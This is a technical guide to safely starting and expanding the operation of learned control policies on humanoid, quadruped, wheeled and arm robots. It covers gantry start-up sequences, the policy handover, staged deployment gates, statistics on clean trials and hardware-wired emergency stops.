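Some humanoids can start without a frame. The H1 can start from a chair if someone holds the bracket on its back while it stands up, but the later H1-2 can't. The G1 and X2 can get up from lying on their backs if the ground is flat and hard and they have no dexterous hands fitted. AgiBot asks for half a metre of clear space around the X2 for this. That may be enough for the movement, but a robot that topples once it is upright can hit things as far away as its own height. AgiBot recommends the frame for developers, who are most likely to be running an untested policy.

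### Zero torque, default posture, policy on

A research policy usually runs in a program on a laptop or on the robot's second computer. Renforce-Dynamics' *trackerLabDeploy-unitree* describes a typical sequence for the G1, H1 and H1-2:

1. The robot hangs from a hoist and starts up into zero-torque mode.
2. The operator switches it to debug mode, in which the joints are damped.
3. The program starts and sets the joints to zero torque. The operator shakes them by hand to confirm this.
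4. At the press of a button, the joints move to the policy's default posture.
5. The operator lowers the robot until its feet touch the ground.
6. Another button starts the policy, and the robot steps on the spot.
7. Once the robot is stable, the operator gradually slackens the rope.

Shaking the joints in step 3 tests whether the program's commands are reaching the motors. The joints resisted movement a moment earlier, so if they now swing freely, the commands are getting through. If they still resist, the program isn't in control, or another controller is also active.

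AgiBot's *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide*, for the larger A2, has the robot start with a very small stiffness gain instead of none. An operator can still push the limbs around, and a wrong target produces only a weak pull. The guide also adds a final step after the policy takes over, in which the operator presses another button to enable the joysticks. This keeps an accidental nudge of a stick from making the robot walk while someone is unhooking it.

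Operators can practise the whole sequence without a robot. Unitree has developers practise in a simulator, where an elastic band replaces the rope. One key lowers the simulated robot to the floor and another releases the band. In SafeRoboticsLab's *unitree_rl_mjlab*, a copy of newer Unitree software, the same control program runs both the simulated and the real robot, and only the network name typed after the command differs. It is wise to unplug the real robot's cable during a rehearsal in case someone types the wrong name.

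### When two controllers command the same motors

On the H1, the built-in motion program starts when the robot powers on. It keeps commanding zero speed even if nobody touches the remote. If a developer's program sends joint commands at the same time, the robot may jitter.

For example, suppose the built-in controller's target for a knee is 0.2 radians, the policy's target is 0.5, and the stiffness gain is 100 newton-metres per radian. When the knee is halfway between, at 0.35, each controller commands 15 newton-metres, but in opposite directions. If their messages alternate, the torque reverses with every message. Neither controller is faulty, and a log of the policy's commands alone would look normal.

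*Unitree G1* (2026), a guide for developers, warns of the same conflict and recommends a software gate that lets only one source of commands through. Without a gate, the operator has to switch the built-in controller off and then confirm that it is off. The confirmation differs by robot:

- On the H1, pressing L2 and A should produce a particular diagnostic posture. If it doesn't, the operator repeats the switch to debug mode.
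- On the G1, a program can ask which motion mode is active. An empty name means that the built-in controller is off.
- On the A2, the developer removes the motion module from a start-up file, restarts the robot and checks that the module is missing from the list of running processes.

Switching off the G1's built-in controller is hazardous because the robot goes limp. It goes limp again when a program switches the controller back on, so the gantry has to carry the robot both times.

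Quadrupeds can have the same gap. In the forum post *[Unitree Go2] mode switch*, one Go2 owner reports that all joint torques dropped briefly at the changeover, even though the new program was already sending commands. The problem is easy to avoid by having the robot lie on its belly during the switch.

Remote controls can also conflict with programs. According to the *GO1 User Manual*, the Go1 quadruped carries out high-level commands from a program and from the handset at the same time, which can make it unstable. When a program commands the joints directly, the handset's commands have no effect. Operators who rely on the handset to stop the robot may discover this only in an emergency, so they need to test the stop beforehand in the mode the policy will use.

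A "success" reply from the robot's software is weak evidence that a mode has changed. On the G1, a stand-up call can return success and do nothing if the program didn't select damping first. According to Menlo's *Robot Control*, the Asimov humanoid silently discards walking commands in damping mode. The program should read the mode back from the robot before sending the next command.

### UniLab's four bring-up stages

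Starting a new policy for the first time requires more caution than a daily start. UniLab divides the first start on the G1 into four stages, each of which adds one new way for the robot to fail.

| Stage | Arrangement | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation only | A gantry holds the robot; the policy runs with the motors disabled | Swapped sensor axes, wrong joint order in the readings, a wrong record of the last action |
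| 2. Motors on | An operator holds the robot while the policy commands the motors | Commands that reach the wrong joint or have the wrong sign, scale or default angle |
| 3. Half rate | The gantry supports the robot while it follows its motion at half speed | Skipped or repeated frames, late commands, gains too weak under load |
| 4. Free standing | The robot moves at full rate, and then the gantry comes off | Balance errors that the rope was hiding, delays that matter only at full speed |

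UniLab names the errors for stage 1 and gives "action mapping" as the purpose of stage 2. The entries for the last two stages are inferred from what each stage adds.

In stage 1, one person tilts the hanging robot forwards, then sideways, then turns it, while another watches the gravity and rotation readings. If the sideways reading changes when the robot tips forwards, two axes are swapped. Moving the robot by hand can't reveal errors in the record of the last action, so someone has to check the log, where each entry should equal the network's raw output one step earlier. A programmer may have stored the joint target instead, which includes the scale and the default angle, and the policy would then receive a wrong input at every step.

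In stage 1, the team can judge the policy's inputs, but its outputs are less useful to check. The joints don't follow the commands, which rarely happens in training, so the outputs may grow large even if the wiring is perfect.

Stage 2 is the most dangerous for people. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, and the knee of the developer version can produce 120 newton-metres of torque, which is about 400 newtons of force at the foot if the lower leg is 0.3 metres long. UniLab has the operator catch the robot by hand, but it seems safer to leave the gantry attached as well and to hold the robot only by the shoulders. The robot's feet should also be on the floor if the policy learned to walk there. The humanoid that thrashed in July 2025 had its feet off the floor.

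A preset movement can test the wiring to the motors before the policy controls them. *Real Robot Deployment Setup*, for the Go1 quadruped, includes a program that moves the body up and down along a fixed path. If the robot leans or twists instead, the fault lies in the joint mapping or the gains rather than the network.

In stage 3, the recorded motion plays at half speed while the control loop runs at its normal rate. The policy receives both the joint angles and the joint speeds of the recording, so the program should halve the speeds too, or they won't match the change in the angles. Some motions can't be slowed. A jump at half speed would require the robot to stay in the air twice as long, so a team should pick a motion that keeps at least one foot on the ground.

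UniLab also calls for the motion's clock to resume without a jump after a short loss of communication. If the clock kept running during a half-second dropout, the next target would be half a second further along the dance.

### The moment of handover

In simulation, every episode begins with the robot in a stable pose. On hardware, as UniLab points out, the policy takes over from whatever state the previous controller left the robot in. The handover therefore requires attention to the robot's posture, the policy's memory of the last few moments, and the size of the first movement.

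**Posture.** The robot should be at rest in the default posture from training, with its weight on its feet. The operator has to let it finish moving into that posture. *Sim-to-Real Deployment*, a project guide for the G1, lists an unfinished three-second move as one thing to check when the robot falls immediately. Menlo's Asimov takes about two seconds to stand but accepts walking commands before it has finished, so the program or the operator has to wait before sending them.

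The gains can also change at this moment. A knee that carries 20 newton-metres at a stiffness gain of 200 rests 0.1 radians from its target. If the driver lowers the gain to 100 but keeps the same target, the torque halves and the knee sinks. This is easier to notice while the rope is still attached.

Many policies receive several past readings along with the current one, but at the first step those past readings don't exist yet. Fourier's *Deploying RL Policy Example*, for the GR2 humanoid, uses the last five readings, each a set of 48 numbers. At the first step, the program fills all five places with copies of the first reading, which is accurate if the robot has been standing still for the past tenth of a second.

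The program should refill the history with fresh readings each time the policy takes over, because old readings would mislead the policy. Zeros would be just as misleading. One of the readings is the direction of gravity, and a gravity vector can't have zero length, so the policy never saw one like that in training. *SkillX* (2026), a project on robot football, also uses a short history on its 25-joint humanoid and includes the previous action in it. If the robot has been holding the default posture, the first "previous action" should be zero.

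**Ramping.** Suppose a joint is at rest 0.5 radians from its target, with a stiffness gain of 100 newton-metres per radian. An abrupt command asks for 50 newton-metres at once. A ramp moves the target there gradually:

target at step *n* = starting angle + (*n* / *N*) × (final angle − starting angle)

Two seconds at 50 steps a second gives *N* = 100. Each step moves the target by 0.005 radians and changes the torque demand by 0.5 newton-metres. The torque stays low if the joint follows the target, but if something blocks the limb, it climbs to 25 newton-metres after one second and 50 after two, which gives the operator a chance to stop the robot.

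The ramp has to start from the joint's measured angle. If it starts from zero, or from the last command of an earlier session, it begins with the jump it is meant to prevent. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1-2's arms snap "violently" to their initial position when its arm software starts, and tells users to place them near that position beforehand. Menlo's direct joint control has no smoothing either, so the first message takes the motors from limp to fully driven. Menlo suggests reading the current joint angles and sending those back for every joint that should stay still.

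A two-second ramp works for the move into the default posture, while the rope carries the robot, but it is too slow for the handover to a policy that has to balance. If a robot's centre of mass is one metre above its ankles, and we ignore any help from its feet, an uncorrected lean of one degree grows to about 1.2 degrees in 0.2 seconds and 11 degrees in one second, and the robot is on the floor in less than two seconds. Fading in the policy slowly would weaken its corrections during that time.

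A short blend is safer, especially if the policy was trained with it. In *Sim-to-Real Learning for Humanoid Box Loco-Manipulation* (2023), researchers mixed the outputs of the old and new policies over ten steps, moving from one to the other in equal increments, and used the same blend in training. They also trained each policy from the states in which the previous one tended to leave the robot, such as slow walking for the standing policy. A team can do the same with its start procedure by recording the robot's actual postures just before the handover and adding them to the training simulation.

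A team can also measure how smooth a handover is. *RPG* (2026), which studied humanoids switching between fighting moves, scored smoothness from 50 steps before each switch to 50 steps after it. Its method reduced the error from 1.95 to 1.64 when the robot switched from jumping to punching. But when the robot switched from one punch to another, the simpler baseline was slightly smoother, at 1.24 against 1.35. Special blending probably matters most when the two postures differ a lot, and starting from the correct default posture avoids much of that difference.

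The safety layer's step clamp is a useful backup. *go2 sim2real deploy*, a project for the Go2, limits each joint to 0.1 radians per policy step, or 5 radians a second. Fourier's example also clips the outputs, but it extends the listed range by one radian at each end. At the GR2's hip gain of 180, a one-radian error produces 180 newton-metres of torque, so that clip offers little protection at the handover.

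### Letting go of the rope

The rope should go slack before it comes off. While the rope is slack, the robot has to carry its own weight, but the rope will still catch it if it falls. A taut rope can hide a policy that makes the robot lean steadily to one side.

The first walking commands should be slow and well inside the range used in training. In *Sim-to-Real Deployment*, the G1's policy was trained to walk forwards at up to 1 metre a second but sideways at only 0.3, so a full sideways push on a badly scaled joystick could command a speed outside that range. Fourier's program uses 90 per cent of the listed speed range and smooths the forward command, so a stick pushed fully forward takes about a second to reach 63 per cent of its effect. When the operator releases the stick, the same smoothing makes the forward command fade out over a few seconds instead of stopping immediately.

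Menlo's Asimov keeps the last commanded walking speed until another command replaces it. The operator should therefore test the zero-speed command within the first step or two.

### Arms, wheels and four legs

A robot arm on a fixed base can't fall over, so its start needs no gantry. In CRTK, a shared software interface for research robots, the robot usually starts disabled, without motor power, and then goes to an enabled state or, if something is wrong, to a fault state. The remaining danger is that the arm may jump, because joint controllers for arms, such as the one from the robotics laboratory utiasDSL, use the same kind of torque formula as those for humanoids. The first target should be the arm's current position, and a ramp should then move the arm to the policy's starting pose along a path clear of the table and people.

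Wheeled robots also stand without power, but wheel commands are often speeds, and a wheel given a constant speed keeps turning. UniLab's *Go2 / Go2W Locomotion Deployment* describes a policy for the Go2W, a quadruped with wheels, that sends wheel speeds and leg angles in one list. If the list is in the wrong order, a wheel can receive a knee angle as its speed. Raising the wheels off the floor for the first command keeps that mistake from driving the robot away.

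Quadrupeds normally start on their bellies. Unitree tells owners of its A1 to put the robot on level ground with its calves folded and no leg trapped under the body. In *Hello World in Real Environments*, a demonstration for the A1, the robot takes three seconds to stand up and then holds still for five before doing anything else. The pause gives an operator time to see a trembling leg or a tilted body. Boston Dynamics' quadruped Spot does not power its motors until it has received signals from its stop devices.

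Quad-SDK's *Hardware Bringup* calls for a harness or hoist the first time its software runs on any quadruped, with an emergency stop within arm's reach. But a hoist isn't enough if the robot is in the wrong mode. In *Controlling GO1 Edu in low level mode*, a user describes a hanging Go1 that drove its legs hard to the end of their range whenever it booted. The fix was to boot it normally on the ground, release the joints, change the mode and only then suspend it.

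For early tests of direct joint control on Spot, Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* offers an optional limit on joint speed. If any joint exceeds it, the robot enters a safety state and stays there until someone clears the fault or powers the robot down. The program has to send the limit with every command, because it doesn't carry over. Each command also needs an end time, so an old one can't run indefinitely.

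### Signs of trouble

If the robot moves violently on the rope, the operator should select damping at once, because the rope will catch it. If it is only trembling or drifting, the operator usually has time to take up the slack first. In both cases the log is worth saving before anyone tries again, since the same files in the same posture will probably produce the same result.

| Sign | Likely causes | Response |
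|---|---|---|
| Jitter as soon as the program starts | The built-in controller is still active | Select damping, switch that controller off and confirm it |
| A steady buzz in the joints | Gains above the training values, or delays that training left out | Stop, compare the drivers' gains, then measure the delay |
| Drift while standing | Sensor offset, a wrong speed estimate or misread foot contact | Support the robot, recalibrate at rest, then check the foot-contact times |
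| A jump at handover | Wrong posture, unfinished ramp, changed gains or an empty history | Select damping and compare the first targets with the measured angles |
| An immediate fall | Wrong joint order, scale or input layout | Return to stage 1 with the motors disabled |

Similar signs can have different causes. The G1 guide describes a robot that keeps shuffling forwards because a separate program is holding its arms out in front. The walking policy doesn't account for the arms, so it keeps stepping to regain balance. Lowering the arms would help, but recalibrating the sensors wouldn't. When a program takes over the arms, the guide recommends raising its share of control gradually from 0 to 1 to avoid a sudden change, and lowering it again at the end.

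Buzzing can also continue after the test that caused it. In *[Unitree H1-2] Unitree Sdk Low Level*, a user reports that an elbow kept buzzing after a direct joint command, even when the standard examples were running again. The user suspected a leftover motor setting. Restarting the robot and repeating the standard example is an easy way to test that idea before changing the gains.

UBTECH's *Troubleshooting* gives a complete procedure for a humanoid that stands or walks unsteadily. The operator stops the robot with its joints stiff, lifts it on its stand, returns the joints to zero, lowers it and keeps it upright for one minute so that the motion sensor can settle. The operator then makes it stand again and checks its balance. If the zero posture is wrong, UBTECH leaves the calibration to its engineers. Until they have done it, every joint angle the policy receives may be wrong, so the robot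 should stay on its stand.

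## Widening operation in stages, from the test area to shared space

A robot's first free steps show that it works for a few minutes, in one place, with its developers watching. Its operators then widen these conditions gradually. Each stage needs a gate, which consists of a written condition that the robot has to meet and a named person who signs that it has. Without gates, operators can end up moving a robot into shared space simply because nothing has gone wrong yet.

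The six stages below combine rules from OSHA and Microsoft with the practice of research laboratories. None of these sources prescribes the whole sequence.

| Stage | Entry condition | Evidence needed to leave | Who signs | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty test area | Controlled start and working stop, with nobody in reach | Clean runs from varied starting positions | Test lead | A fall, a broken limit or an unexplained movement |
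| 2. Reduced speed with a spotter | Known stopping distance at this speed | A set number of trials in which the spotter never had to act | Test lead and spotter | Any stop by the spotter |
| 3. Full speed behind barriers | A barrier beyond the robot's reach, fall and stopping distance | Stopping distance at full load, staged hazards, clean trials | A safety engineer outside the training team | A contact, a fall or a longer stopping distance |
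| 4. Site acceptance | Final tool, floor, network and safeguards in place | Tests under the site's own conditions | Integrator and user | A failed safeguard or conditions outside the tested range |
| 5. Supervised work near people | Approved risk assessment, trained staff | A log of stops, near misses and completed tasks | Safety office and site manager | A near miss or a rising number of interventions |
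| 6. Routine work | Tested monitoring and a tested way back to the old policy | Continuing records and periodic stop tests | Site manager | An alarm, an injury or a change to the robot or its work |

*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for tracking robot policies and their training data, has a useful form for the signature, a deployment ticket that lists the evidence, the risks that block release, the approvals required and the policy to return to if the release goes badly. Software recommends one of four outcomes (deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data), and an operator confirms any deployment or rollback. The option to collect more data is useful when a robot has had too few trials to show whether it passes or fails.

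A gate should also require the robot to finish its task, because a robot that never moves would pass a gate that only counts violations. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a safety filter for simulated arms that removed at least 98 per cent of violations on five of six tasks. The filter worked by discarding whole actions, but the arms completed none of the tasks.

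### What the accident studies can show

OSHA's case for taking care before routine work begins rests partly on the Swedish and Japanese studies. These studies are much older than OSHA's current manual, which its *Robotics* page dates to September 2021. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* called them "recent" in 1987. At that time OSHA listed programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair as the dangerous periods. It later added assembly and installation.

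OSHA did not name the studies in 1987, but they are probably the ones in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a report for the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH. Two newer counts allow a comparison. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covered injuries in Korea, and *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) covered deaths.

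| Study | Cases | Activity or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1979 | 15 accidents among 270 robots in 2.5 years | Pressing the wrong controls was a common cause |
| Japan, 1983 | 18 near accidents | Its authors, who also drew on the Swedish study, put most accidents in teaching, testing and maintenance |
| Sweden, 1984 | 36 accidents | 13 in programming, maintenance and start-up |
| Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 46% in operation, 43% in maintenance, 11% in installation or preparation |
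| United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Maintenance in 24 |

The old studies are small, and their categories are loosely defined. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe the same 36 Swedish cases but count 15 in repair, programming or set-up. Helander and Karwan add that 28 of the 36 involved "manual manipulators", so the cases may be weak evidence about robots. Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, repeat a 1985 warning that many robot accidents may have gone unrecorded.

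Counts like these also don't measure how dangerous an hour of commissioning is. In Korea, 11 per cent of accidents happened during installation or preparation. An hour of that work was more than five times as dangerous as an average hour if it took up 2 per cent of the robots' time, but safer than average if it took up 20 per cent.

This evidence doesn't give an accident rate for learned policies, because the early robots replayed stored movements and Layne found that most of the American deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. But a person can also stand within reach of a powered robot running a learned policy and misjudge its next movement. With a stored program, this situation arises mostly during installation and maintenance, while a team that retrains its policy every month recreates it each time.

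### Reduced speed and the spotter

A spotter is a second person who watches the robot and holds the emergency stop. Microsoft tells its robot users to consider one where appropriate. Researchers who test learned policies on arms sometimes take more precautions. In *HazardArena* (2026), which tested whether policies would carry out dangerous instructions, a supervisor watched every real trial with an emergency stop within reach. The team also made the hazards harmless by disconnecting the power strip from the mains, using a soft mannequin as a baby and leaving a cigarette unlit.

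OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second for every part of the installation during manual programming, because the programmer may be standing within reach. The limit is a reasonable first setting for an arm running a learned policy, although OSHA did not write it for a policy that runs by itself. Helander and Karwan call the limit "clearly arbitrary". They trace Japan's stricter recommendation of 140 millimetres a second to an experiment in which a robot moved towards 11 people when they had told it to rise. The participants took 0.53 seconds on average to release the button, and two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds.

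In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at 140 millimetres a second travels 20 centimetres, and one moving at 250 millimetres a second travels 36 centimetres. A wheeled robot moving at one metre a second travels 1.4 metres. Braking adds to these distances, so the spotter's position should depend on the robot's speed.

People also tend to come closer to slow robots. Helander and Karwan describe Japanese experiments in which volunteers chose the closest distance they thought safe from an approaching arm. The median was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 460 millimetres a second, but only 1.3 centimetres at 140 millimetres a second. The volunteers also judged it completely safe to reach under an arm that had paused for three or four seconds. They were students in a laboratory, so factory workers may judge differently. Still, it is wise to mark the spotter's position on the floor, especially with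 a learned policy, which may end a pause at any moment.

A speed limit protects people less well from a robot that can fall. If a rigid pole 1.3 metres tall topples, its top hits the floor at about 6 metres a second, some 25 times the manual limit. A humanoid's spotter therefore has to stand farther away than the robot is tall, however slowly it walks. Operators should slow a humanoid by lowering its commanded walking speed, because slowing its joints directly can make it fall.

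### Full speed behind barriers

Trials at reduced speed provide little evidence about full speed, where the robot needs more room to stop and travels farther during any delay. The count of clean trials should therefore start again when the robot moves to full speed.

The barrier needs as much attention as the robot, because the robot can pin someone against it. In July 1984 a die-casting operator in the United States died after a robot pinned him against a steel "safety pole", which the company had installed to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the railings around the robot had gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres, and the man had finished the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pressing, and his co-workers could not free him until someone fetched a second control pendant. Before a full-speed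 run, a team should look for places where the robot could trap someone against a fixed object, and practise releasing a trapped person.

Ordinary trials rarely contain the situations that hurt people, so testers have to stage them. In *WAtcher* (2026), researchers put a bottle in a UR7e arm's path, stood a cup near the table edge or made the arm approach too low. Without a guard, the learned policy caused a hazard in 43 of 60 layouts. A guard that predicts the outcome of each movement reduced the number of hazards to 6, and the arm completed 44 tasks instead of 18. A version adapted only on simulated data allowed 25 hazards. A team that relies on a guard should therefore test it on the real robot, with soft or cheap objects.

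### Acceptance at the site

A site acceptance test shows whether the robot works with the site's own power, network, neighbouring machines and environment. OSHA has no standard specifically for robotics, but its guidance is that the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working installation, should perform the test and the user should verify it. This combines the integrator's knowledge of the equipment with the user's knowledge of the building. When one employer does both jobs, someone other than the tester should still verify the results.

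A robot can go through the first three stages in a laboratory or the integrator's workshop, but the new installation still needs its acceptance test before it starts up. Microsoft requires an initial start-up plan for each new robot, with mechanical, electrical and operational tests with and without power. The unpowered tests come first, and the powered tests should start at reduced speed because the floor and surroundings are new.

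For a learned policy, the test should also compare conditions at the site with the range covered in earlier trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding the conditions under which a policy fails, gives such a range for picking and placing with a Franka arm: a friction coefficient above 0.49, objects lighter than 0.94 kilograms and joint errors below 0.01 radians. These limits apply only to that set-up. Anyone can weigh the heaviest object at the site, and if it weighs 1.2 kilograms, the earlier trials don't cover it.

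If the site already has a working controller, the new policy can first run in *shadow mode*. It receives the live readings and logs the actions it would have taken while the old controller moves the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this before a limited release. However, the old controller's actions determine which situations arise, so shadow mode can't test how the new policy would recover from its own mistakes. This matters most for walking robots, because each step changes the next reading.

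### Working near people

At Microsoft, a team must get a risk assessment approved by the company's safety office before starting work with a robot. Users or managers prepare a hazard analysis with the operators for each new robot or robot-related task. A mobile service robot without a defined route needs an escort or a monitor with a direct line of sight whenever it operates. It must not stop where it blocks an emergency exit or fire equipment, which is easy to overlook when planning where a robot should stop.

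An escort should watch the space around a mobile robot's wheels or feet as well as its arms. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. In these accidents, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes software with separate rules for simulation, real operation and spaces shared with people. Activating a new skill in simulation needs no human approval, but the riskier activations in shared space do need it.

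Before routine work begins, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls for testing both the monitoring and the switch back to the old policy. *ROBOGATE* tracks the success rate over the last 100 cycles and gives a warning when it falls by 5 per cent and a critical alarm at 10 per cent. A policy that normally succeeds 95 per cent of the time will set off the warning by chance in about 3 per cent of separate 100-cycle windows, or once every three or four days at 1,000 cycles a day. A warning is worth investigating, and a critical alarm is reason to send the robot back a stage. A collision or a fall should send it back at once, whatever the success rate.

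### How much a run of clean trials proves

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

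| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Doctors use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples above 30 and checking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. On a robot, looking thoroughly means checking the logs for contacts and for commands that the safety layer corrected. A trial that the spotter ended early isn't clean, and leaving it out of the count makes the bound invalid.

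Laboratory tests are often far too small to show that a robot is ready for the next stage. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 trials of each method per task. The best method assembled a gear in 25 of its 30 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 per cent. Thirty trials are enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but even if all 30 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

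Some robots are fast enough to run more trials. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of robots that practise without people resetting the scene, an arm made about 1.5 attempts a minute under one of the study's two rules. At that rate, 3,000 trials would take about 33 hours. A humanoid that needs five minutes per trial would take 250 hours. Even after 3,000 trials, a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day could still fail once a day. That may be acceptable if the robot drops a sponge, but not if it falls on someone.

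One failure in 100 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 4.7 per cent, and two raise it to 6.2 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, passes a policy only if this bound is no higher than the target set for deployment. To meet a target of 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a team needs 99 trials without a failure, or 157 trials if it allows one.

The team has to choose the required number of clean trials before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failure without fixing anything, it will eventually get 100 clean trials in a row from almost any policy. With a true failure rate of 3 per cent, one batch of 100 trials has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, but ten batches have a 39 per cent chance of including a clean one. The team should restart the count after a real fix and keep every earlier attempt in the record.

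Independence is harder to achieve. Because a policy's failures aren't random, 100 runs from one starting pose may provide little more evidence than one. Trials on the same day also share a battery, a calibration and an operator. *Practice Is Not Free* looked for signs that one failure made the next more likely and found none, but had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.2, then 100 trials in ten sessions provide about as much evidence as 36 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 to about 8 per cent.

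All the trials in one room share its floor, lighting and layout. Suppose a robot slips on polished floors under a given policy, and one room in five has a polished floor. A team could run 3,000 trials on carpet without a failure and learn nothing about this problem. To estimate what share of rooms would cause trouble, the team has to count rooms instead of trials. By the same formula, the upper bound on that share is 95 per cent after one room without a failure and 14 per cent after 20, provided the team picked the rooms at random from those where the robot will work. Few teams can test 20 rooms, which is the main reason to test again at each site and to start there with supervision, even after thousands of trials without a failure elsewhere.

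### What to repeat after a change

Retraining a network is a reason to repeat every stage. Programmers can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line to see what changed, but as Qin and colleagues point out, a retrained skill has no such list of changes, and a team can check its behaviour only statistically. New training examples for picking up cups may alter how the arm moves near a person, because the same weights produce both movements. An older manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, supports defining a new start broadly, because its definition of initial start-up includes the first application of motor power after modification, program editing, maintenance or repair.

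Relying on monitoring to catch a bad update after release is risky. In simulation, Qin and colleagues tried to release 12 skills they had deliberately made worse. A test before release blocked all 12, although the researchers say the way they calibrated it nearly guaranteed this. A detector meant to catch such skills after release missed 3 of 12.

One argument for testing only what changed is that full retesting takes time and effort. Qin and colleagues' test also rejected 22.5 per cent of the sound updates, and each rejection means more trials or a delay. If every update takes weeks, a team may postpone one that fixes a dangerous fault. Repeated trials also put people near a powered robot more often, which is the situation in many of the accidents above. Some evidence still applies after an update. For example, retraining the policy doesn't weaken a limit on an arm's speed set by a separate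 safety controller.

Which tests to repeat after retraining a policy depends on what each test measured. Clean trials are evidence only about the policy that was tested, so it seems right to repeat them in full. A measured stopping distance remains valid as long as the brakes, load, speed and floor stay the same. It also seems right to keep the results for the barriers and the unchanged safety layer. Testing only part of the policy is defensible only if its skills are separate networks and just one of them changed. Even then, the team should test the transitions between skills.

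| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | The trials from the empty test area onwards, including every situation in which an earlier version failed |
| New gripper or tool | On an arm, everything from reduced speed onwards, with new stopping distances; on a humanoid, everything from the gantry onwards, because the weight affects its balance |
| New floor | Little for an arm on a fixed base; stopping tests for wheels; trials from the empty test area onwards for legs |
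| New task | The risk assessment, then everything from reduced speed onwards |
| New room, same task | Site acceptance and supervised work |
| Changed safety layer or limits | The unpowered checks and tests, then every stage that relied on the changed part |

A large change may also bring new legal duties. When several changes are planned, it is best to introduce them one at a time, so that it is clear which one caused a failure.

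In a fleet, approving a new policy should be separate from switching it on. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a process in which the team validates the new network once, and each robot must then pass its own compatibility check before the policy becomes active. A robot that fails keeps its current version. Returning to an old policy also needs a check. Qin and colleagues warn that the surroundings may have changed since the team trained it, so a version that worked in March may not suit the robot's floor or gripper in June.

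## Building an emergency stop that works when the policy does not

Each stage of expanding a robot's operation depends on someone being able to stop it, even when the policy or the computer running it has failed. The emergency stop therefore needs to reach the motors without relying on the policy or that computer.

### Crashed, frozen and mistaken policies

When a policy's program crashes and no watchdog intervenes, the motors keep following the last command. An arm presses against anything in its way, a wheeled robot may drive on, and a walking robot stiffens mid-step and will probably fall.

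A frozen program is harder to notice than a crashed one because the operating system still lists it as running. If a second program passes the policy's output to the motors and keeps resending the last target with a new time stamp, a watchdog that checks those time stamps won't detect the freeze. The policy's program should therefore time-stamp each command, and the program that forwards it should keep that time stamp unchanged.

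A policy can also run on time but command the wrong movement. A stop that relies on the policy to make the robot stand still is then unreliable. With a policy like the H1-2's, releasing the joystick changes only three of the 45 numbers that the network receives, and the robot may not stand still in response.

Switching the policy off doesn't necessarily make the robot safe either. *Deployment & Field Operations*, a user's notes on running a whole-body policy on a Unitree G1, describes a key that deactivates the policy. The motors then keep their last gains and hold their positions, but nothing balances the robot.

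The table compares three places to put a stop.

| Fault | Key in the policy's own program | Separate program on the same computer | Circuit wired to the motor drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's program crashes or freezes | Fails | Usually works | Works |
| The computer crashes or loses power | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The data cable to the motors breaks | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The policy commands a wrong movement | Works if the program puts the motors into a safe mode | Works if it can override the policy | Works |

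A team can test this independence with the robot on a gantry or with its wheels off the floor. In separate trials, they end the policy's program, pause it, and unplug the computer it runs on, pressing the stop button after each fault. The motors should respond the same way each time.

### From the button to the drives

A typical wired stop works like this:

1. The button contains two contacts that are closed in normal use, with a small current flowing through each. Pressing the button forces both contacts open.
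2. A safety relay monitors the two currents. If either one stops, the relay opens its own output contacts. If only one stops, the other button contact may have stuck, so the relay also blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
3. The relay's outputs supply a voltage to the safe-torque-off inputs of the motor drives. When that voltage disappears, a circuit in each drive blocks the electrical pulses that produce torque. The drive may still receive targets from the policy, but it can't act on them.
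4. For a category 1 stop, the relay first signals a motion controller to brake. A timer then removes the torque after a set delay, even if the braking failed.

A cut cable or a loose plug interrupts the current just as pressing the button does, so the most common wiring faults stop the robot. A short circuit is more dangerous, because current can bypass the open contact. Many safety relays send brief test pulses down each channel to detect short circuits. A technician can check the design on an unpowered robot by disconnecting one channel at a time and confirming that the relay drops out and won't reset.

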